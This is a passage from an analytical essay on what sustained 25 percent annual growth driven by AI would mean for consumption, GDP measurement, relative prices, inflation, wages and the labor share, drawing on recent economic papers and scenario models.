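At 25 percent growth, only an extraordinary rise in inequality could keep median consumption flat for long. In the example, the nine households' share of consumption falls from 75 to 37.5 percent in one doubling, and it would have to halve again every 3.1 years. After ten years, giving them another 8 percent of total consumption would be enough to double theirs. If the poorer half of a country began with 25 percent of consumption and had only 1 percent thirty years later, it would still consume 32 times as much as before. Sharing a small part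 of total consumption could therefore help people a great deal, but growth wouldn't make anyone more willing to share. People who live from their work and own nothing have no automatic claim on what machines produce, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation would lower the share of income that goes to workers.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models how consumption could fall behind output. It defines "Ghost GDP" as the growth of output minus the growth of total pay, so if output grew by 25 percent and pay by 5 percent, Ghost GDP would be 20 percentage points. Workers spend most of their income and owners of capital save most of theirs, so as income shifts from workers to owners, consumption falls relative to output and money changes hands less often. Firms that sell less then cut costs by replacing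 more workers, which reduces spending again. The richest fifth of Americans account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI could take over.

In the model, people consume 85 percent of income from work and 15 percent of income from capital. At today's labor share of 56 percent, total consumption comes to 54 percent of output, compared with the actual figure of 68 percent. Much of the difference comes from the 15 percent, which is well below the 30 to 40 percent that Chen cites from other research and makes the test more severe. Even if the labor share fell to zero and consumption fell to 15 percent of output, growth of 25 percent a year would make up the loss in 5.8 years. But this is again an average, and without transfers all of that consumption would go to people who own capital.

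Chen calls the exercise "a stress test, not a forecast". In the median of 2,000 simulations, new kinds of work absorb the displaced workers and nothing dramatic happens. Demand collapses in about 14 percent of the simulations, but that share depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the inputs, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. In the scenario with rapid AI progress, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with 5 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

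The model fits a slower economy better than one growing by 25 percent a year. One of Moll and Imas's conditions for fast growth was that somebody has to buy the output. If households buy less, then firms, governments or foreigners must buy more, or output will stop growing. A true shortage of demand is therefore a reason to doubt that 25 percent growth would happen. If it does happen, the danger is that most of the growth will be in machines and weapons.

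Chen acknowledges that falling prices would counteract the loss of income. If total spending in dollars stayed flat while real output grew by 25 percent, prices would fall by 20 percent a year. Someone whose pay fell by 10 percent could still buy 12.5 percent more. Chen assumes that the loss of income outweighs the fall in prices. This is more likely if firms keep the cost savings as profit, if households spend mainly on housing, health care and education, where AI may cut costs less, and if they have debts fixed in dollars.

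Debt can reverse the result over time. Take a household with an income of $60,000 and mortgage payments of $20,000. After the first year of such falls in pay and prices, it has $34,000 left after the mortgage instead of $40,000, but lower prices let it buy 6 percent more than before. If pay and prices keep falling at the same rates, the amount it can buy keeps rising for about four years. It then shrinks because the mortgage payment stays fixed while pay falls, and a little over ten years from the start, the payment takes the household's whole income. Central banks would try to prevent such a fall in prices.

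### What does real GDP measure?

The calculations so far treat real consumption as a quantity, like liters of water. The economist Philip Trammell thinks this is a mistake. He told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and gave the example of a Mongol economy in which people consume only horses. They ride them, drink their milk and use their skins. More horses make life better, but only up to a ceiling, which is below the life of a middle-class American today. Thirty years of 25 percent growth would give them 808 times as many horses but no antibiotics. Yet any sensible index of consumption must double when the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses their consumption will measure higher than the American's.

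Statistical agencies avoid the worst of this by weighting each product by what people spend on it. In Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the formula is

*g* = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + …,

where *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and σ₁ is its share of spending. If people spend 20 percent of their money on something and its quantity rises 1 percent, real consumption rises by 0.2 percent. Once people have had enough of horses they spend little on them, and further horses hardly count.

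Measured growth can depend enormously on which year's prices are used as weights. In a simple example, people spend $90 a year on haircuts and $10 on computers. The number of haircuts stays the same, while the number of computers doubles every year and their price halves. Over ten years, the economy grows 103-fold at the first year's prices but only 11 percent at the final year's prices. The United States used to measure growth at the prices of one fixed year, and the collapse in computer prices made the results increasingly arbitrary. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) describes the method that replaced it in 1996. Statisticians now calculate each year's growth from the prices of that year and the one before, and link the years into a chain. In the example, this gives growth of 7.6 percent a year, or a little more than a doubling in ten years.

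Linking the years makes measured growth depend on the path an economy takes, as well as on where it starts and ends. Trammell imagines two histories of the United States that are physically identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Measured growth would differ between them, because each product's weight depends on what people were spending when its output grew fastest. The problem disappears only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good however rich they become, but real people don't behave this way. Epoch AI's Anson Ho objected that work in physics also depends on the path taken, yet physicists still call it a quantity. That may be right, but two economies could still each average 25 percent growth for thirty years and offer very different lives at the end. Binder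 avoids the problem by forecasting physical output without converting it into GDP.

New products make the problem worse because an agency has no price from last year to compare with this year's. The agency adds a new product to its price survey some time after launch, so the figures never include the benefit of being able to buy it at all. When a better model replaces an old one, statisticians can estimate the value of the improvement. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) gives the example of vacuum cleaners. If 10 percent more suction usually adds $10 to the price, a model that has 10 percent more suction and costs $10 more hasn't become more expensive. Agencies make this adjustment for only some products. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) pointed out in 1997 that chaining doesn't correct errors in the detailed consumer price indexes, which BEA used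 for about three quarters of consumer spending.

### Does measured growth overstate or understate the gains?

Past measurement errors seem mostly to have made growth look too slow. City Journal describes a working paper in which two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogs. Measured with existing price indexes, Americans' consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990. After allowing for better quality, the researchers found that it grew 39-fold. The difference is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would barely matter next to 25 percent growth. But if AI brought new and better products ten times as fast, the error could grow too, and nobody has a good way of estimating by how much.

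*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) measures well-being without using prices. It estimates how much people value the rest of their lives from how much money they will accept to run a small risk of death. By this measure, the lifetime well-being of Americans has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about twofold by the standard calculation. The results are preliminary and fragile. Changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point turns the sevenfold gain into threefold or sixteenfold, and the baseline estimate shows well-being falling slightly since 1980. The study is good evidence that GDP can miss a great deal, but weaker evidence of how much it has missed.

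Medicine is the clearest case of a gain that GDP undercounts. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest people of the nineteenth century, died of an infection in 1836, and nothing then on sale could have saved him. A cheap cure adds little to GDP, even if it saves lives. GDP also undercounts free software, although a City Journal reader noted that advertising revenue brings some of its value into the figures. A proposed measure called GDP-B would help correct this by surveying people about how much they would have to be paid to give up a free service.

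Household robots could even make consumption appear to fall. The full price of a restaurant meal counts as consumption, but when people cook at home, only the ingredients count. If a robot cooked as well as the restaurant, a family might eat out less and live better while its measured spending fell.

GDP growth is more likely to overstate the benefit to people when it comes from more copies of existing things. A tenth television adds its full price to GDP, but does less for its owner than the first. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off, but as they spend more on music, measured growth falls towards 1 percent. In the long run, real GDP is higher in the world without music. So 25 percent growth made up of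 more food, clothes and cars could benefit people less than 10 percent growth that includes new medicines. Trammell does accept that GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to roughly the things they spend money on.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that economists have mostly neglected what people would want from all this extra output. Researchers usually study how much AI will raise productivity, and few study what the higher productivity will be for. Coyle argues that economic value comes from meeting human needs, so a problem stops driving growth once people have solved it. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to earn an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than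 half a second. Yet electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing, which once transformed Europe, is 0.5 percent. Coyle expects whatever AI makes abundant to shrink as a share of GDP in the same way, while people spend more on relationships, trust and things made by hand.

This doesn't rule out fast growth, since electricity made possible many of the things that people now buy instead of light. But it makes 25 percent much harder to sustain. If people spent 30 percent of their money on things whose supply grew by only 2 percent a year, the supply of everything else would have to grow by 35 percent a year for the weighted average to reach 25 percent. If they spent 60 percent on such things, the rest would have to grow by about 60 percent a year, and if they spent 90 percent, the rest would have to more than triple every year.

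## Which prices would fall and which would rise?

Growth of 25 percent a year would make things that machines can produce much cheaper relative to those that depend on people's time or on land. Whether dollar prices rose or fell would depend instead on how fast total dollar spending grew. If output grew by 25 percent, prices would rise by 2 percent on average if spending grew by 27.5 percent, and would fall if spending stayed flat.

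Economists distinguish the general price level, which is an average of all prices in money, from relative prices, such as the price of a haircut measured in shirts. Central banks influence total spending, mainly through interest rates, so they can do a lot about the general price level but very little about relative prices. Most central banks in rich countries aim for inflation of about 2 percent.

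### Why haircuts get dearer when shirts get cheaper

Suppose a factory worker makes one shirt an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn $30 an hour. Ignoring materials, a shirt and a haircut each cost $30. Better machines then let the factory worker make two shirts an hour, so the factory can still sell shirts at $30 and pay $60 an hour. Barbers start leaving for the factory, and barbershops have to match that pay to keep them. A haircut still takes an hour, so its price rises to $60, the price of two shirts.

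This is the Baumol effect, also known as Baumol's cost disease. The second name is misleading, because nobody in the example is worse off. The barber can buy twice as many shirts, and the factory worker can still buy a haircut with an hour's pay.

AI could change one of these steps. If machines make shirts without any workers, shirt factories no longer compete with barbershops for labor, so they don't push up barbers' pay. A haircut would still cost more relative to a shirt, because shirts would get cheaper. But barbers' pay relative to everyone else's would then depend on how much people with money want haircuts from a human.

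Farming has gone through the whole process. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed in the eighteenth century and that less than 2 percent do now. Farming's share of GDP fell from about half to a couple of percent, according to Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report, which a commenter quotes in *On not feeling the AGI*, a LessWrong forum discussion. Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single machine. Corn now sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Even if corn were free, the chips would cost only 2.5 percent less, because the rest of the price pays for trucks, storage, packaging and shops, which still need a lot of human work.

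Something similar happened with computers. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Yet over 25 years in which computers spread everywhere, the share of US GDP paid for them fell from 3 to 2 percent, according to his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

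Spending on a technology can still rise for years before falling prices bring it down. Computers' share of spending rose during the 1990s, and AI is in a similar phase now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

### How much must people keep spending on what machines make?

Suppose the supply of automated goods grows by 30 percent a year and the supply of human services by 1 percent. If people keep spending the same share of their money on each, the price of services relative to goods rises by about 29 percent a year (1.30/1.01). A haircut that costs as much as one shirt today would cost as much as 12.5 shirts in ten years and about 1,900 in thirty.

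With these numbers, the earlier formula for measured growth becomes

*g* = *s* × 30% + (1 − *s*) × 1%,

where *s* is the share of spending that goes to automated goods. For *g* to reach 20 percent, *s* must be 19/29, or about two thirds. For 25 percent it must be 83 percent. Everything that needs human hands or a good location would then have to fit into the remaining 17 percent of spending, and many households spend more than that on housing alone.

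The assumption that the proportions stay the same is also optimistic. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people replace one thing with another. If it is 1, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of haircuts leads people to buy about 10 percent fewer of them relative to shirts, and spending shares don't change. If it is one half, people buy only about 5 percent fewer, so haircuts take up more of the budget. The table starts from 25 percent growth and uses an elasticity of one half.

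| Years from the start | Price of a haircut in shirts | Spending on automated goods | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 83% | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 58% | 18% |
| 10 | 156 | 28% | 9% |
| 20 | 24,000 | 3% | 2% |

In this example, factory output is still growing 30 percent a year in year 20, but people spend so little on factory goods that this adds little to overall growth. Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who also reviewed Davidson's report, wrote that explosive growth might "eat itself" in this way. If people who lose factory jobs can freely become barbers, the supply of haircuts grows faster than 1 percent a year. In the simplest model, in which labor makes both goods, a haircut then costs 12.5 shirts after ten years instead of 156, and the slowdown takes twice as long.

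Life could keep improving even if measured growth were slow. In the table, people have 190 times as many automated goods by year 20 as they had at the start. As Coey (2025) argues, great abundance is compatible with slow GDP growth, so a forecast of abundance could be right even if a forecast of 25 percent growth were wrong.

Coey adds that the elasticity can change, because inventors have good reason to look for substitutes for whatever has become expensive. Baumol's standard example of a service that cannot become more productive was a string quartet. People have since found recordings a decent substitute for most purposes, though not for everyone or on every occasion.

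### How tightly do the bottlenecks bind?

Bottlenecks also occur inside production, where the slowest task can hold back all the others. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

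where *s* is now the share of GDP that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is one half, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Suppose AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by 19 percent. An economy growing by 25 percent a year gets that much in about nine months.

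But the result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5, the same automation of cognitive work raises GDP by 50 percent, and at 0.75 it more than triples GDP. The default setting in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, implies an elasticity of about 0.61, which would raise GDP by 87 percent. No one can observe the right value for an economy in which machines do most of the thinking, because no such economy has existed.

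The calculation also leaves out any further work by people whose tasks were automated. If they move to the remaining tasks, output rises further. If people did all the tasks to begin with, the exponent then becomes 1 / (1 − σ). The table shows how much output could grow in that case and how many years of 25 percent annual growth would produce the same increase.

| Work that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
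|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times (4 years) | 5.8 times (8 years) |
| 75% | 7.2 times (9 years) | 34 times (16 years) |
| 95% | 72 times (19 years) | 2,000 times (34 years) |

These figures are upper limits because they assume infinitely productive machines, though they ignore any improvement in how well people do the remaining work. They suggest that a decade of 25 percent growth is possible with people still doing much of the work. Besiroglu argued in Asterisk that output could rise 10 or 100 times even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks, and the middle row makes the lower end of that range look reasonable. Thirty years of such growth is much harder because it multiplies output by 808. Machines would have to take over about 93 percent of the work at the higher elasticity and 99 percent at the lower one.

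How long growth lasts therefore depends on how quickly machines reach the last few tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* describes two opposing effects. Each newly automated task adds to the automated share of GDP, while falling prices shrink the share that comes from tasks machines already do. In one of the paper's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost every task is eventually automated, yet automated goods settle at about a third of GDP and growth stays steady. The paper leaves open which effect would be stronger, because that depends on details of automation that nobody knew well enough.

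More recent models give mixed results. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve as they collect data, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti project much slower growth when they base the speed of automation on American history. If AI continues the past pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In another version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Updated figures in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) put growth in that version at 13 percent by 2040, which is extraordinary by past standards but only about half the central case here.

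The historical estimates are less certain than the model's precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model. The model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, although companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. It also leaves out digital workers, who could relieve the shortage of human labor. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy responded to the first point by arguing that companies have always had this incentive, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent. Besiroglu replied that past automation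 needed human engineers to redesign each process, whereas more computing power can produce AI that handles many tasks at once. If he is right, past growth is a poor guide to how fast the economy could grow next, though his argument seems more plausible for office work than for plumbing.

Potlogea and Ho conclude from their simulations with GATE that Baumol effects are "overrated". But the simulations cover bottlenecks between work tasks much better than bottlenecks in consumer demand. A commenter in *On not feeling the AGI* noticed that GATE in effect has a single consumer good, so the model can't represent people who have enough shirts but too few haircuts. The GATE paper acknowledges that its treatment of demand is simple and leaves out how different products complement each other. The simulations are good evidence that a few unautomated tasks need not stop growth, but they don't address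 the problem shown in the haircut table.

Another commenter replied that the slow sectors only have to grow fast enough, not as fast as the rest, and that by the same argument 3 percent growth would have seemed impossible in a farming society. This is a fair objection to ruling out fast growth altogether. But for the economy to grow 25 percent a year, the slow sectors would also have to grow very fast unless people spent little on them.

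Advances in AI may not settle the argument soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve.

### What would happen to a household's budget?

The table gives the likely direction of each price compared with the average of all prices, assuming that machines improve faster than people and that most customers still prefer a human for personal care.

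| Purchase | Relative price | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Falls to almost nothing | A few sellers with no competition |
| Clothes, furniture, appliances | Falls a lot | Shortages of metals or energy |
| Groceries | Falls | Shortages of farmland or water |
| Medical tests and advice | Falls a lot | Rules that require a doctor for every decision |
| Nursing and surgery | Rises | Robots that hospitals and patients trust |
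| Restaurant meals with waiters | Rises | Diners who stop caring who serves them |
| Child care | Rises | Parents who accept robots |
| Rent in popular places | Rises | Much more building, or people moving away |

Groceries would get cheaper mostly because moving, storing and selling food would cost less. Corn is already such a small part of the price of corn chips that better farming could hardly lower that price, but driverless trucks and automated warehouses and shops could. People also wouldn't eat 25 percent more each year. Vollrath suggests that if AI made farmland ten times as productive, people might reasonably choose to grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land. That would be very good for forests but wouldn't increase food output.

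In medicine, cheap advice could raise spending on hands-on care, which would stay expensive. AI Frontiers expects the cost of diagnosis to fall sharply, while nurses and other staff still have to insert drips, change sheets and move patients. If free and excellent diagnosis finds more treatable illnesses, hospitals will need more of that hands-on work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing several other jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

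Restaurant meals could split into two kinds with different prices. Americans spend several times as much on restaurant meals as on computers, according to AI Frontiers, partly because cooks and waiters have become only slightly more productive over many decades. The price of a meal that machines cook and deliver would follow the price of groceries, while the price of a meal with a chef and waiters would follow the price of haircuts. Many people would probably eat machine-made meals on most days and save the other kind for occasions such as birthdays.

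Child care can rise in relative price without becoming unaffordable. If one carer looks after four children and earns the average wage, each place costs a quarter of the average wage, plus the cost of the building, whether the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year or by 25. The price of a place rises far more than the price of a shirt, but parents on average pay can buy it as easily as before. It becomes harder to afford for families whose income grows more slowly than average pay. If average pay rises ninefold in ten years and a family's income rises fivefold, child care takes almost twice as large a share of the family's budget, even though the family can buy far more of everything that machines make.

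Rent has no such link to wages, because nobody can produce more land in the middle of a city. Robots could make construction much cheaper, but the price of the site would depend on what other people were willing to pay for it.

### Falling price tags or rising wages?

A central bank could let the same growth reach people through higher incomes or through lower prices. The next table uses the shirts and haircuts again, with constant spending shares and growth of about 25 percent. In the middle column, the central bank keeps average inflation at 2 percent, and in the last column it keeps average dollar income flat.

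| | Today | After ten years, 2% inflation | After ten years, flat incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | $30 | $24 | $2.18 |
| Haircut | $30 | $295 | $27 |
| Average income | $60,000 | $653,000 | $60,000 |

The average person can buy the same things in both cases. With today's inflation targets, prices would look something like the middle column. Each year, manufactured goods would get about 2 percent cheaper, personal services would get 26 percent more expensive, and average incomes would rise even faster. Many people would call that an inflation crisis. Even Guyana's much milder inflation led to political complaints about the cost of living.

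The choice matters a great deal to people whose incomes are fixed in dollars. After ten years of 2 percent inflation, a person still earning $60,000 could afford about a quarter more shirts than today but only a tenth as many haircuts. If average incomes stayed flat in dollars instead, the same $60,000 would buy almost 14 times as many shirts as today and slightly more haircuts. Falling prices would spread the gains to people who cannot negotiate a raise, but they would also make existing debts harder to repay, as in the mortgage example. Central banks would therefore probably keep their inflation targets at first.

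Hitting those targets would be hard. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns that AI affects demand and supply at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether an economy is overheating. Prices could well rise early in a boom, as companies compete for the equipment and workers to build new plants. Once those plants start up, supply could grow faster than spending and pull prices down.

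Errors in forecasting growth would also be larger. Suppose a central bank aims for 2 percent inflation, expects output to grow by 10 percent and steers total spending accordingly. If output actually grows by 25 percent, prices fall by 10 percent. If the bank instead expects 25 percent growth and output grows by only 10 percent, inflation is 16 percent. Figures for past growth might not help much either, if statisticians had to revise them as heavily as Ireland's did for 2025.

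## What would happen to jobs, pay and working hours?

The average incomes in the price tables include profits, interest and rent, but most people live mainly on what they earn from work. Whether growth of 25 percent a year would reach them depends on the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers. The conventional figure for the United States is 60 percent. Average pay is output per worker multiplied by the labor share. If the number of workers stays the same, 25 percent growth changes average pay as follows.

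| Labor share falls from 60% to | Pay after 10 years | Pay after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 9.3 times | 808 times |
| 30% | 4.7 times | 404 times |
| 6% | 0.9 times | 81 times |
| 1% | 0.16 times | 13 times |

If the economy grew 25 percent a year, the effect on pay would depend on how fast labor's share of income fell. If it fell from 60 percent to 1 percent in ten years, the average worker would lose 84 percent of their pay. If the same fall took thirty years, they would earn 13 times as much as today. For pay to stay the same, the labor share would have to shrink by a fifth every year, to 48 percent after one year and 6.4 percent after ten.

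### What would set wages?

Pay rises most if human work remains essential to the economy. In the earlier bottleneck calculation, machines that are infinitely productive at three quarters of all work raise output 7- to 34-fold. What the machines make then costs nothing, so all income goes to the people doing the remaining quarter, and average pay rises as much as output.

Pay can also rise enormously while the labor share falls to almost nothing. Suppose machines are a good but never perfect substitute for people, so that each additional machine makes an hour of human work slightly more valuable. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 2, and growth comes entirely from more and better machines, pay rises with the square root of output per worker. After thirty years of 25 percent annual growth, pay would be 28 times as high and the labor share would be about 2 percent.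 The economist William Nordhaus published a model of this type in 2021. Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), counts it among the many models in which the labor share approaches zero once automation goes far enough.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers, with robots where necessary, can do any job using a finite amount of computing power. No employer then pays a translator more than it costs to run software that does the same work. But pay doesn't fall to zero, because computing power is scarce and hiring a person frees some of it for other uses. Once the computing needed for each job stops falling, pay levels off, while output keeps growing with the number of computers. If average pay doubled and then stayed there, the labor share after thirty years of 25 percent annual growth would be 0.15 percent.

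Restrepo expects machines to take over all the work the economy needs to keep growing, such as energy, logistics and science. People might keep other jobs, for example in hospitality or crafts, because machines would be more valuable elsewhere. Those jobs could last indefinitely, but their pay could not exceed the cost of automating them.

Restrepo proves that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI if labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much as they would earn there. The proof fails if they also need land or energy, because the automated economy would be bidding for those too.

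Scarce land is also one way pay could fall below what a person needs to survive, the much darker result in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025). Artificial workers could become so numerous that one more worker, human or not, adds very little to output. How little depends on how much other inputs grow. In a standard production function where labor accounts for 60 percent of output, a thousandfold increase in workers cuts pay by 94 percent if everything else stays fixed. If machines and buildings also increase a thousandfold, and the only fixed input is land, which accounts for 5 percent of output, pay falls by 29 percent. Modest technical progress would make up that loss.

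Growth of 25 percent a year requires people to build machines very fast, so the smaller fall is closer to the central case. But in that example an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before, and people need some land for food and shelter. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) calls labor "economically redundant" once a machine that replaces a person costs less than keeping the person alive.

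In a reply to Barnett, Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, argued that AI is better seen as capital, which has raised wages throughout the industrial era. He also argued that AI will take over jobs unevenly, with people moving up to manage teams of AI workers. One reader said they dreaded having to "step up into management." Another answered that people could do the work they love as a hobby, just as gardeners dig by hand even though farmers use tractors.

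Crawford's reply is more convincing about the next couple of decades than about what sets pay once machines can do management work too. At that point, Crawford expects people to live from what they own, and Barnett doesn't really disagree. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse but living standards will rise sharply, because people also have income from investments and other sources.

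Rising pay would be a poor guide to future pay. In a talk titled *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek said that automation would probably raise wages up to some threshold and that they would then collapse suddenly. Restrepo describes how this could happen to a single profession. As machines take over its other tasks, people move into the last one that machines cannot do, and they may earn a large premium for it. Once software can do that task too, pay drops at once to the cost of the computing. If the limit is computing power rather than what software can do, machines take over gradually and pay falls much more gently.

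### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's economists, models what the first few years might look like. It divides American workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive jobs, in management, the professions, sales and offices. The rest, such as builders and electricians, do work that AI does not directly affect in the model. Each scenario sets how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much it saves, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks appear for people.

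By the model's measures, AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by 2030, or nearly half of all cognitive work. In that scenario, AI also more than doubles productivity wherever people use it, replaces the worker nine times out of ten, and creates no new tasks.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
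| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth stays below 20 percent even in the extreme scenario. The 15.4 percent figure is a logarithmic rate, equal to 16.6 percent in the ordinary measure, and the economy reaches it only in the last year.

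Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI. GDP is 32 percent larger, but workers receive 45 percent of it instead of 60 percent, so their pay still equals about 60 percent of what GDP would have been without AI (1.32 × 0.45 ≈ 0.60). The whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. When AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to whoever owns the machine, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

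Accountants and programmers lose in this scenario, and electricians gain. Cognitive jobs fall by more than a fifth in three and a half years, and the people who held them have trouble getting other work. Whether cognitive workers are hurt more by lower pay or by unemployment depends on how fast employers cut pay. If employers cut pay at once, unemployment among these workers would be 2.6 percent, but they would earn 42 percent less than without AI. If employers hardly cut pay, 24 percent of them would be out of work.

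The average wage depends just as much on how easily firms can add capital. In the extreme scenario, it is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. It would be 30 percent higher if firms could get any amount of capital at today's cost, and 9 percent lower if capital were hard to expand. A shortage of chips and power plants could therefore make workers poorer, because they would still lose tasks to machines while the owners of those scarce machines earned higher returns.

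Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and no government has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. Jack Clark of Anthropic believes such growth would supply the money. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he said, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

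The model leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out the kind of slump in demand that Chen simulated, and most of the ways automated research could speed up automation. By the earlier calculation, decades of 25 percent growth would require machines to do more than nine tenths of all work, which would have to include a lot of wiring and plumbing. The electricians' 34 percent raise could then be the kind of temporary premium Restrepo describes.

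In July 2026 Peter McCrory, one of the model's authors, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market, Fortune (2026) reported. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen more among people whose tasks AI often automates than among other workers. This doesn't rule out the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults and entered the typical answers into the model. The results were close to the substantial scenario, with growth of 5.3 percent in 2030.

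### Would people still pay for other people's work?

Some jobs might survive however capable machines become, because customers want a person to do them. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls these jobs the relational sector and includes nurses, teachers, therapists, performers and personal chefs in it. Imas's *What will be scarce?* gives the example of Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafes, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

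Imas expects rich societies to spend more on such work as AI makes everything else cheap. This is partly because of the Baumol effect, but more because people want different things as they get richer. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. Household budgets show a similar pattern. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

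Experiments suggest one reason machines might not satisfy this demand. In a study by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not get it. In a study by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21 percent if AI had been involved, apparently because buyers felt that AI could always make another. The experiments show that people can value the same object differently depending on who made it, though findings about art prints may not apply to services such as nursing.

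Trammell had taken the other side a little earlier, in the essay for Forethought, although it begins with an example in which human work takes over the whole economy. People in the example get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, *K*, and at most 1 from human services, *L*:

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

With *L* fixed at 1, human services account for 15 percent of spending when *K* is 2.5, 52 percent when it is 5 and 99 percent when it is 10. If *K*, the supply of machine-made goods, grew by 25 percent a year, it would rise from 2.5 to 10 in about six years. Human services can come to take up almost all spending even if people have only a mild taste for them, provided that people tire of everything machines can make.

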